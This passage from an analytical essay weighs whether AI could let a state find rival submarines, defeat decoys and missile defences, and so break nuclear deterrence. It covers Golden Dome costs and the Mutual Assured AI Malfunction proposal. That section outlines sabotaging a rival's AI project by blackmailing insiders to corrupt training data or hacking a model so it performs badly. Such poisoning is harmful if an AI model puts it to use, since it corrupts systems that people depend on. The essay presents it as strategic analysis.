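The other difficulty is that submarines move. An underwater drone that detects every submarine within 5 kilometres and travels at 10 kilometres an hour would sweep 2,400 square kilometres a day. American submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres, and sweeping 30 million once in a day would take 12,500 drones. Under the standard formula for random search, a search that covers an area *k* times over finds a given moving target with probability 1 − e⁻ᵏ. One full sweep therefore has only a 63 per cent chance of finding each submarine. Raising this to 95 per cent would take three sweeps in a day, or 37,500 drones. The drones would then have to follow the submarines they found, unless the attacker struck immediately.

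A bastion is much smaller. Three sweeps of one million square kilometres would take 1,250 such drones, which a rich country might be able to afford. But Russia and China can defend their bastions with aircraft, mines and attack submarines, and new sensors are easier to install near home than off an enemy's coast. Stefanick therefore thinks the same advances will help protect missile submarines before they help anyone hunt them across an ocean. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

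Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, can find quiet submarines. But a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much further away than the searcher can detect an echo, so it has time to leave. Stefanick also considers whether an enemy could attach a tracking device to the hull. The defender could guard the submarine as it leaves port, and a signal strong enough for the enemy to pick up would also reveal the device to the crew.

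Pimpale is more optimistic about the attacker's chances. He argues that AI could make known surveillance technologies cheap enough to deploy on a large scale. The methods he considers for finding submarines include radar and lidar satellites. Radar might detect the disturbance a submarine makes at the surface. Stefanick accepts that this can happen in some conditions, but he finds no available evidence that it works reliably in the open ocean against deep, slow submarines.

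Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the light that returns. Light fades rapidly in water, and it must travel down to the submarine and back. If it loses 5 per cent of its strength per metre, a submarine that dives from 100 to 200 metres cuts the returning light by a further factor of nearly 30,000. More satellites would give more chances to look, but they would not remove this limit, and a submarine can go deeper without much difficulty.

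The most recent study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), also considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, can improve detection, and that the gains are gradual. The more pessimistic *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warns that countering detection may become impossible, but it looks as far ahead as the 2050s.

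Stefanick and Sanchez seem right about American submarines, because their case rests on the size of the ocean as well as on today's sensors. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) similarly objected in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American submarines were becoming vulnerable. The Soviet experience shows that noisier boats near an enemy's bases can be vulnerable. This fits Cote's (2019) view that a submarine's vulnerability depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. It is less clear that China's submarines are safe, because they are probably noisier than America's and must pass close to American allies to reach the open Pacific.

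All these forecasts should be treated with some caution, because a navy that learned to track its rival's submarines would keep that secret, as the United States did. Lieber and Press therefore call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy. A force that depends on hiding could go from safe to exposed almost overnight, and its owner might not notice.

### Decoys and deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that is hiding its forces, because that side can use AI to deceive the searcher. The defender controls some of the data the searcher relies on and has a strong incentive to corrupt it. Much of the discussion about AI and nuclear forces overlooks this and treats the search as a problem of finding patterns in data.

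Suppose a country has 100 real launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's software classifies 90 per cent of each correctly. The software will label 90 launchers and 90 decoys as real. The attacker will waste half its weapons on decoys and still miss ten launchers. To be sure of hitting those ten, it would have to attack all 1,000 vehicles. Software that is right 99 per cent of the time will still miss one launcher, and the defender may be able to restore the old error rate by improving its decoys.

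AI could help the defender plan how decoys move or generate radio traffic like that of a real missile unit. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A defender might also let its rival watch launchers operate one way for years and then use them differently in a war, so that the rival's software, trained on peacetime data, fails.

Combining different sensors makes deception harder. An inflatable truck may look right in a photograph but have the wrong heat or radar signature, and a decoy that gets everything right could cost nearly as much as a real truck. The defender also has to guess which sensors its rival has. Deception therefore can't guarantee that enough weapons will survive. But an attacker needs to be confident that it has found nearly everything, and a few good decoys can destroy that confidence for much less than it would cost to hide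 an entire force.

### The odds of destroying everything

Even very good methods of attack can give poor odds of complete success. If a rival has *n* submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent chance *p* of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is *p*ⁿ. With 12 submarines, that is about 54 per cent if *p* is 95 per cent, and about 89 per cent if *p* is 99 per cent. Even in the second case, there is about a one-in-nine chance that at least one submarine survives, and Winter-Levy says a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads.

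The odds of destroying all of a rival's hidden weapons depend heavily on how many there are. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, partly because only a handful of submarines would be at sea. If three were at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, it would have an 86 per cent chance of destroying all three. If the rival also had 50 launchers on the roads, the same chance against each would give the attacker only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 50. A state that fears an attack can therefore make its forces much harder to destroy by sending out more submarines and launchers, though its rival may see this as preparation for war.

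In practice, the attacker's failures would not be independent. For example, the software might recognise a class of submarine by the sound of a pump that the rival has secretly replaced on all 12. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared flaw like this, and it would let the submarines escape, the chance of destroying all 12 falls from 89 to 80 per cent. Improving the success rate against each submarine from 99 to 99.9 per cent would raise the overall chance only to 89 per cent. It could not exceed 90 per cent unless the attacker made a shared flaw less likely.

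Correlated errors can make complete success more likely. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, its chance of destroying them all is 54 per cent if the attacks are independent, but 95 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. However, independent failures would usually leave only one or two submarines, while a shared failure would leave all 12. Missile defences that could perhaps cope with one submarine's missiles would then face the whole fleet's.

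A leader would have no good way to find out beforehand which of these situations applied. A navy would need about 300 successful trials in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a method works at least 99 times in 100. It can practise following submarines and compare the number it is tracking with the number missing from port, but it cannot practise sinking them or rehearse attacks on every submarine, launcher and silo at once. A realistic rehearsal might look like the start of a war. Peacetime trials also would not reveal tricks the rival was saving for wartime.

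Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. A cautious president shouldn't, even if the system had performed well for years, because that record would come from peacetime. The rival's leaders face a similar uncertainty. If a submarine returns from patrol without detecting a pursuer, they can't tell whether nobody followed it or the pursuer was too quiet to hear.

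## Could missile defence cancel retaliation?

An attacker that missed even one submarine in a first strike would have to shoot down that submarine's missiles. Pimpale thinks missile defence makes a disarming strike viable because it lets the attacker miss a few weapons and survive. Existing defences couldn't reliably stop even one submarine's missiles, so the argument depends on AI making much larger defences affordable.

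### Three chances to intercept

In the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, a long-range missile's burning engines make it easy to see. It also hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit can stop all of them. But the interceptor has to be close by, and most launches take place deep inside enemy territory, which is the main reason for putting interceptors in orbit.

In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. That gives interceptors time to travel far, so one base can protect a very large area. But decoys are difficult to handle in this phase, because space has no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels just like a heavy warhead. In the terminal phase, the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and the balloons fall behind. By then the defender has less than 30 seconds, and each battery of interceptors protects only a small area.

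Suppose a missile releases 4 warheads and 20 decoys that the defender can't tell apart. Firing two interceptors at each object would take 48 interceptors for one missile. Better software might pick out the warheads, perhaps with the help of lasers. A laser pulse would vaporise a thin layer of each object's surface, and the recoil would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a warhead. AI could also help the attacker design better decoys. Pimpale notes that China has already objected to THAAD in South Korea, partly because the system might separate Chinese decoys from real warheads.

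The United States has 44 midcourse interceptors in Alaska and California to defend the whole country, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it to 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96 per cent, but 44 interceptors can then engage only 11 warheads, even without decoys. Russia has a local defence around Moscow, and China has no publicly known nationwide system.

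### How many warheads get through?

If a defender fires *k* interceptors at each of *n* incoming warheads, and each interceptor independently succeeds with probability *q*, the expected number of warheads that get through is *n*(1 − *q*)ᵏ. Suppose 100 warheads survive a first strike, and each meets two interceptors that succeed 90 per cent of the time. Both miss with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so on average one warhead gets through. The chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A third interceptor for each warhead would raise that chance to 90 per cent. With today's 55 per cent success rate, two interceptors each would let about 20 warheads through.

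If whatever defeats the first interceptor always defeats the second as well, ten warheads arrive instead of one.

Pimpale thinks it highly likely that improved ground-based interceptors could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads. If four interceptors were fired at each warhead, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of hitting it, the chance of stopping all 320 would be about 97 per cent. That would take 1,280 interceptors, but he expects each rocket to carry tens of small ones, so 64 rockets carrying 20 each would be enough, which is a plausible number. It is much harder to achieve a 90 per cent success rate against an enemy using decoys.

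### Would AI make defence cheaper than attack?

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to neutralise one more enemy weapon, divided by the cost of that weapon. If it is above one, the enemy can overcome the defence by building more weapons.

American missile defence planners first prepared for a few dozen Soviet intercontinental missiles, but by the mid-1960s there were hundreds. They then planned a system called Nike-X, whose fast interceptors had such short ranges that a large city might need several batteries. The government cut the plan back to Safeguard, a defence for missile silos. Safeguard became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to end its funding the same year.

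In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. He argues that AI could cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, a tenth of the missile's, by automating most of the design, certification and administration. Building more interceptors would then make sense. He expects especially large savings in defence because paperwork is heavy and only people with security clearances can do the work, whereas an AI system would need clearance only once.

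His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production and launches.

If AI eliminated the first two categories, a $10 million interceptor with the same cost structure would still cost between $3.1 million and $5.1 million, and the ratio would be between 3 and 5. To reach $100,000, AI would also have to remove 97 or 98 per cent of the cost of building and launching. Some of that cost is engineers' pay, but much of it is technicians' wages, materials and parts. Research budgets also include propellant, hardware and test facilities, which AI can't replace with software.

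Pimpale replies that the price of parts also includes a lot of design work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. This is a good point, but star trackers are expensive partly because manufacturers make few of them. Mass production would spread the design and testing costs over more units even without AI. Pimpale suspects that a company like SpaceX could make America's $70 million ground-based interceptor for about a quarter of the price without AI.

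He also cites an index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and his co-authors, which places aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. An industry can be exposed to AI without its costs falling, and the 70th percentile is not especially high.

More importantly, design is mostly a fixed cost, while the cost-exchange ratio depends on the cost of each additional interceptor. If AI eliminated a $10 billion design cost, a country building 100 interceptors would save $100 million on each, but a country building 100,000 would save only $100,000 on each. AI would therefore save the least per interceptor in the very large programmes that Pimpale has in mind, where most of the money goes on manufacturing.

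Construction and testing are also obstacles. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price of the $70 million interceptor to about $3 million, but its silo costs about $21 million and would hardly get cheaper. The total would fall from $91 million to $24 million, or by 74 per cent. He suggests keeping several interceptors together to share the cost of the silo. Flight tests would still need real rockets and targets, and a leader would presumably want many tests before relying on the system to protect the country.

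Pimpale assumes that only one side's costs fall. If AI made both interceptors and missiles 90 per cent cheaper, the ratio of defence costs to attack costs would still be 10. To break even, the defender would have to cut its costs by a factor ten times as large as its rival's, which is unlikely if both have powerful AI.

### Interceptors in orbit

Trump's Golden Dome plan includes interceptors in orbit. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), an independent estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, puts the cost of a system that would broadly meet his order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for 60 per cent of that total.

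The missile defence system modelled by the Congressional Budget Office would need 7,800 armed satellites to engage just ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The satellites have to fly low, at 300 to 500 kilometres, to reach a missile before its engines burn out. At that height they can't stay over one place, so most of them are always out of range. Two shots at each of ten missiles take 20 satellites, so only one in 390 is in the right position. Drag from the thin air also brings them down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites.

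Pimpale assumes that many more satellites are needed but reaches a far lower price:

| | CBO | Pimpale |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit | 7,800 | 100,000 |
| Missiles engaged at once | 10 | 10, from one place |
| Launch cost per kilogram | $500 | $100 |
| Cost per satellite, with launch | $22 million | About $200,000 |
| Replacements | Included for 20 years | Not included |
| Total | $743 billion | About $20 billion |

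Replacing his satellites as often as CBO's would raise his total to about $77 billion over 20 years, which the United States could still afford. The more important difference is his price per satellite, which is 110 times lower than CBO's. Cheaper rockets can't explain the gap, because launches account for less than 5 per cent of CBO's cost.

Pimpale's estimate starts with Brilliant Pebbles, a 1987 plan to put 10,000 interceptors in orbit. In 1988 a government estimate put the production cost at $1.6 billion for several thousand interceptors, which Pimpale converts to between $0.88 million and $1.47 million each in today's money. He then divides by about ten to allow for mass production and AI. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because the government scaled the plan down in the early 1990s and cancelled it in 1993, so nobody found out what the interceptors would have cost. CBO's figures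 are uncertain too, and PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes CBO's description of them as "one illustrative approach", but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 110 for Pimpale's estimate to be right.

Even at Pimpale's price per satellite, the cost-exchange ratio is poor for the defender if a rival fires many missiles together. By his estimate, the defender needs 10,000 more satellites, costing $2 billion, for each extra missile launched from the same place. With CBO's more favourable figure of 780 satellites per missile and Pimpale's satellite price, each extra missile still costs the defender $156 million. Pimpale's $1 million missile is only an illustration, and real ones cost much more. But even at $70 million per missile, the current price of a ground-based interceptor, the defender would spend more than twice as much as its rival.

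Defence is easier if the missiles are launched from different places or at different times. The satellites circle the whole Earth, so the same constellation can intercept one missile from Siberia and another from the Pacific. They also move more than 400 kilometres a minute, so if a submarine takes a minute between launches, new satellites have time to arrive. Orbital interceptors would therefore work best against a few missiles that survived a first strike, and worst against missiles launched on warning from a field of silos. Submarines could gather to fire together, but this would make them easier to find.

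*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that much better lasers, space-based interceptors or a massive increase in industrial output could in theory neutralise retaliation. But it identifies three serious problems with missile defence, the first of which is scale and cost.

### Where Golden Dome stands

In May 2025 Trump said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be ready in three years. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, now estimates $185 billion through 2035. His estimate is so far below CBO's that the Pentagon, which hasn't published a full design, must be planning a smaller system, paying for part of it from other budgets, or both.

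The first stage, due by 2028, mostly connects and upgrades existing US systems. It is meant to deter a limited attack by a state such as North Korea, or a strike intended to kill America's leaders. A second stage, planned for 2035, would add lasers and other less mature technology.

The programme's first public test, in June 2026, used directed energy against drones and cruise missiles. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called it a full success, but OKDIARIO's *The U.S. just ran the first test of its Golden Dome shield* (2026) notes that the Pentagon did not immediately disclose the type of weapon or the number of targets. The test is no evidence that Golden Dome can stop an intercontinental missile, which is a very different target.

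The orbital interceptors are at an earlier stage. The US Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for prototypes. In November 2026 officials dropped several companies from parts of the competition after disappointing early tests of software and propulsion, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but is still competing to build hardware. Firefly, one of the two companies in Pimpale's cost comparison, was among those dropped. Prototype flights are planned from 2027, a final test against a missile in flight for 2029, and purchases from 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

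That schedule depends on money that Congress may not provide. The White House budget office lists $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in 2027, but $17.1 billion of that depends on a special budget bill that can pass the Senate without Democratic votes (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, reports that they have doubts about the interceptors' cost and necessity. Guetlein has said he will abandon the interceptors if they prove too expensive.

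### Ways around a shield

Russia and China could overwhelm CBO's system with the missiles they already have. They could also make interception harder by building missiles that burn out sooner, which the Soviet Union was already developing in the Cold War. The area an interceptor can reach grows roughly with the square of the time available, so halving that time would raise the number of satellites needed about fourfold, from CBO's 7,800 to about 31,000. A rival could also blind tracking satellites with lasers or shoot down interceptors before launching its missiles, though it would have fewer means to do so after suffering a first strike.

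Other weapons avoid the usual path through space. Russia's Avangard and China's DF-ZF are glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, where their course is hard to predict for midcourse interception. They still launch on ordinary rockets, so orbital interceptors could attack them during the boost phase. They are also heavy, so Russia's Sarmat missile can carry only three Avangards, compared with 16 ordinary warheads. An orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead briefly into orbit, can attack from an unexpected direction but needs a larger rocket than a truck or submarine can carry.

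Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with theoretically unlimited range, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to explode off a coastal city. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed that Poseidon works as claimed. Orbital interceptors designed to hit rising rockets would be no use against it. Pimpale thinks sonar and ordinary torpedoes could stop it, but a defender would have to pay for this coastal defence as well as the one in space.

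These weapons would add little to what Russia and China can already do to the United States if they fire first. They matter more as insurance in case the United States strikes first and then uses missile defence to stop the retaliation. Extra warheads are also most valuable in that case. CBO thinks both countries might enlarge their arsenals even though they could already overwhelm the system it analysed. The United States could then spend over a trillion dollars on missile defence and face more warheads than it does now.

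## How large an AI lead would end deterrence?

Better ways of finding submarines or shooting down missiles endanger a rival's second strike only until the rival adapts. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how quickly the threatened states respond. If they respond too slowly, the leader could attack with much less fear of retaliation until they adapt.

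The length of this window depends on three delays: the time the leader needs to build and deploy an invention (*B*), the time before the rival notices (*d*), and the time the rival then needs to adapt (*A*). The window lasts *d* + *A* − *B*, and if that is zero or less, the rival adapts in time. For illustration, a network of seabed sensors might take eight years to build. A rival that noticed after two years and needed five more to respond would be ready a year early. But better software for analysing satellite images might take only six months to deploy. If the rival noticed after two years and needed one more to respond, its mobile launchers would be exposed for two and a half years.

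Secrecy may therefore matter as much as speed. Winter-Levy points out that rivals can see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, but may not know that it has become much better at interpreting data it already collects.

### How long adaptation takes

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper for Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that defence planners rely on "two separate clocks", one for how fast a country develops weapons and one for how fast science advances. They expect AI to speed up science and weapons development to fall behind. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late this century. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade.

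Science can surprise planners. In a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that rate, accuracy would have reached the level of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s, but AlphaFold arrived a few years later. An analyst in 2015 would have had no sound basis for predicting that jump.

But unlike a prediction about a protein, which is finished when the computer produces it, a method for detecting submarines still needs sensors, ships and trained crews. The leader's shipyards are slow too, and the defender has quicker options than building a new submarine, such as sending more of its existing ones to sea or covering roads with netting. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist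 James Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies couldn't hunt them.

Generous and colleagues doubt that anyone can fix every weakness AI might find in existing forces. They would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. They accept that this could start an arms race.

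Even slow adaptation may be enough to preserve deterrence. The Soviet Union took years to protect its submarines from American trackers, but Winter-Levy says the American advantage never made a disarming strike possible. The Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so its whole arsenal was not exposed while its submarines were vulnerable.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Among the states with large nuclear arsenals, China is best placed to answer American AI with its own. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the best American models. Digital Today (2026) reports that this made it roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. DeepSeek claims to be three to six months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI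 Rivalry* cites estimates of about seven months and suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies are using AI to develop their next models faster.

A newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, appeared in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The German broadcaster DW (2026) describes China as just a few months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than a company's tests of its own product, but it concerns an older model. All these comparisons also leave out whatever the companies haven't released.

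If US and Chinese AI improve along the same path, China reaches each US capability about eight months later. That delay hardly matters to a project that takes eight years, but it could matter much more if AI begins to do AI research by itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. An eight-month lead would then equal nearly seven years of progress at the old rate.

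However, the armed forces might never benefit from much of that lead. If a weapon takes two years to design and six to build and test, designing it ten times faster cuts the total from 8 years to 6.2. To use most of its seven-year advantage, the leader would need to speed up building and testing. It would also have to train people and change military plans, which Winter-Levy expects to take longer than the technical breakthrough.

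For threats that need new hardware, an AI lead would therefore probably have to last several years to end deterrence against China. A few months might be enough for software that works with existing satellites and weapons, but only if the leader already had enough of both and could trust the software with its survival.

### A gradual climb or a sudden jump

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived threats from new weapons partly because each improvement came slowly enough for rivals to respond. In its hypothetical example, the United States acquires a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine in service. The United States would have been tempted to attack before Soviet forces became more varied, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to attack first.

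The essay predicts that AI will cause a jump of this kind by automating military research. An arsenal would then protect a state only for a while, and the state could use that time only if it had powerful AI of its own. China would probably keep its deterrent. Russia has a larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its economy and forces will become obsolete. The smaller nuclear states would be even easier to overpower.

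The prediction about Russia seems too confident. The essay's main evidence is that the Soviet Union collapsed without a military defeat, but Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and still deters the United States with it, so a state can lose its economic influence and keep its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Russia also has access to some good AI, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. It would still need chips to run them on a large scale and money to maintain its submarines.

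Fearon thinks even superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would not enable a reliable disarming strike against well-prepared forces. He argues that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, we can imagine endless threats and no policy will help, so he looks for limits on what AI could do. If a commander chooses a submarine's route by tossing a coin in private, AI can't predict the route before the order goes out, although a sensor might still find the submarine later. AI also couldn't reliably estimate the odds that an attack would succeed if nobody can rehearse it.

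These are good reasons to doubt that primacy would last, but they are less reassuring about a sudden jump. Fearon's conclusion applies to well-prepared forces, and forces prepared for today's sensors might not be prepared for next year's. He acknowledges that how quickly a state responds will depend on its politics and organisation. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, does not expect artificial general intelligence before the 2030s and thinks economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to absorb it. If he is right, most nuclear states will have time to adapt.

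In the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage also disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the period in which nobody knows how advanced their rivals are. Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and governments neglect safety. For nuclear forces, Kreps's argument seems weak, because a state that needs a decade to protect its submarines gains little from learning promptly that its rival can find them.

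### What a surviving arsenal protects

Goldstein and Salib expect that if AI breaks deterrence, states will take extreme risks to restore it. For example, a weak state might hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote part of its own territory and threaten to explode them all there, hoping the effect on the climate would be bad enough to deter an attacker. Missile defence would be useless against this threat because the weapons would never be launched.

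If deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race may still gain a great deal, though it will not rule the world. Nuclear powers usually fight proxy wars with conventional weapons, and a state with much better AI could expect to win more of these wars and might start more of them. The United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but would lose its ability to police the world.

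Winter-Levy argues that once both sides have nuclear weapons, resolve matters more than relative power. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have little ability to make North Korea do anything it strongly opposes. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which strength and skill decide, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea can accept more risk than much stronger countries because its leader cares more about staying in power than they care about removing him.

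The argument is strongest when a state's survival is at stake. A state with a large AI lead could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the example of Taiwan. The United States could slowly build overwhelming conventional forces, use AI-written propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over the island would end in humiliation, and then press for independence. It could also weaken China's economy through individually deniable attacks.

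The leading state wouldn't know which demand would finally provoke its rival, because governments sometimes endure a lot and sometimes react violently to a small insult. The essay suggests that AI might anticipate or manipulate what the rival's leaders do, but also predicts that those leaders would have AI advisers to help them detect this. Taiwan is a hard test for this strategy, since China's government seems to care about it more than almost anything else outside its present control. The strategy would probably work better on issues that matter less to the rival.

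Hendrycks and colleagues call this lesser advantage "subnuclear dominance" and distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Subnuclear dominance requires a much smaller AI lead and seems much more likely.

### What would primacy buy?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviets from blockading West Berlin for most of a year. Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked strike, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

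Not everyone favoured restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but China tested its first bomb in 1964.

The American monopoly also fell short of primacy, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. A state that could disarm its rival with little harm to itself would be more tempted to do so. In August 1945 the United States used both of its available bombs against Japan, which couldn't retaliate in kind, though that was during a war, when leaders are much less reluctant to use force. The four years of monopoly show that a powerful weapon doesn't automatically make other states obey, but they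 are poor evidence that a state with primacy would never use its advantage.

Conquest would also be harder than disarmament. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and lost both wars. Still, a rival government might give in to nuclear threats without an invasion, particularly if the demands were limited.

Leaders also disagree about how much retaliation they could accept. Many academics think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. The American government has long thought it worth limiting the damage, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Against 600 warheads, a leader who would accept two explosions must stop 99.7 per cent of them, while one who would accept 20 must stop only 96.7 per cent, so the second, more ruthless leader needs a smaller AI lead.

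A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that automation could lower the required lead further, because an AI-run economy could restore its software from copies after a war. The author agreed that leaders who no longer needed their citizens' labour might take more risks with those citizens' lives. He worried more that such leaders would make reckless demands and start a nuclear war by accident than that they would start one deliberately.

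### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States could also try to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states avoid bidding for AI dominance because they expect their rivals to sabotage the attempt. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they see MAIM as an addition to nuclear deterrence rather than a replacement.

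A state's response would escalate in steps, beginning with spying on the rival's AI developers. The state could then bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt training data, or hack computers so that the finished model performs badly. Training is unpredictable enough that this might look like bad luck. If secret methods failed, the state could openly attack the cooling or power supply of data centres, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten other things the rival values. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer virus that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.

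Hendrycks and two colleagues think states can't protect their AI projects well enough to escape this threat. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could interfere during construction. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also recommend that states build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from reckless governments, and accept inspections so that rivals don't mistake ordinary AI services for a bid for dominance.

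Sabotage could help preserve nuclear deterrence by delaying the leader. If it set the leader's AI project back by a year, the rival would have another year to build decoys or spread out its launchers. But there are several reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter the leader from pursuing the project.

Sabotage of its AI project would hurt a state much less than nuclear retaliation, because the state would lose money and time rather than its cities, and could try again. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that repeated delays are all a rival needs, but the rival would have to keep finding and damaging the project, while the developer needs to succeed only once.

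Mueller observes that an attack small enough to hide may have limited effects. Bombing data centres would be more effective, but it would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals probably discourage such large attacks, though nobody knows exactly which attacks would be small enough to avoid a nuclear response. He also notes that states can't both protect their AI projects as well as possible and leave them vulnerable to reassure others. Since leaders usually prefer protection, an agreement not to fortify data centres might not last.

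It's also unclear when a state should act. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a model could become dangerous through a series of ordinary improvements. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a facility and report only whether it was breaking the rules, without revealing secrets. They admit this is speculative.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, challenges the comparison with mutual assured destruction more directly. Tan models a race in which the first state to deploy advanced AI takes everything, but an accident would be equally disastrous for both. In simplified form, let *q* be the chance of an accident, *V* the value of winning and *D* the damage from an accident. A state that deploys first can expect (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −*qD*. The difference is (1 − *q*)*V*, so *D*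 cancels out and neither state has a reason to wait, however large *D* is.

Nuclear retaliation is different because a state can avoid it by not attacking. Sabotage also targets the state that races, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan's model is therefore a better argument against relying on fear of accidents than against MAIM. The model also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser's nuclear weapons still protect its territory and government, second place is worth much more, and states have less reason to race. A secure second strike might therefore slow the AI race as well as limit what the winner can do.

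### Preventive war

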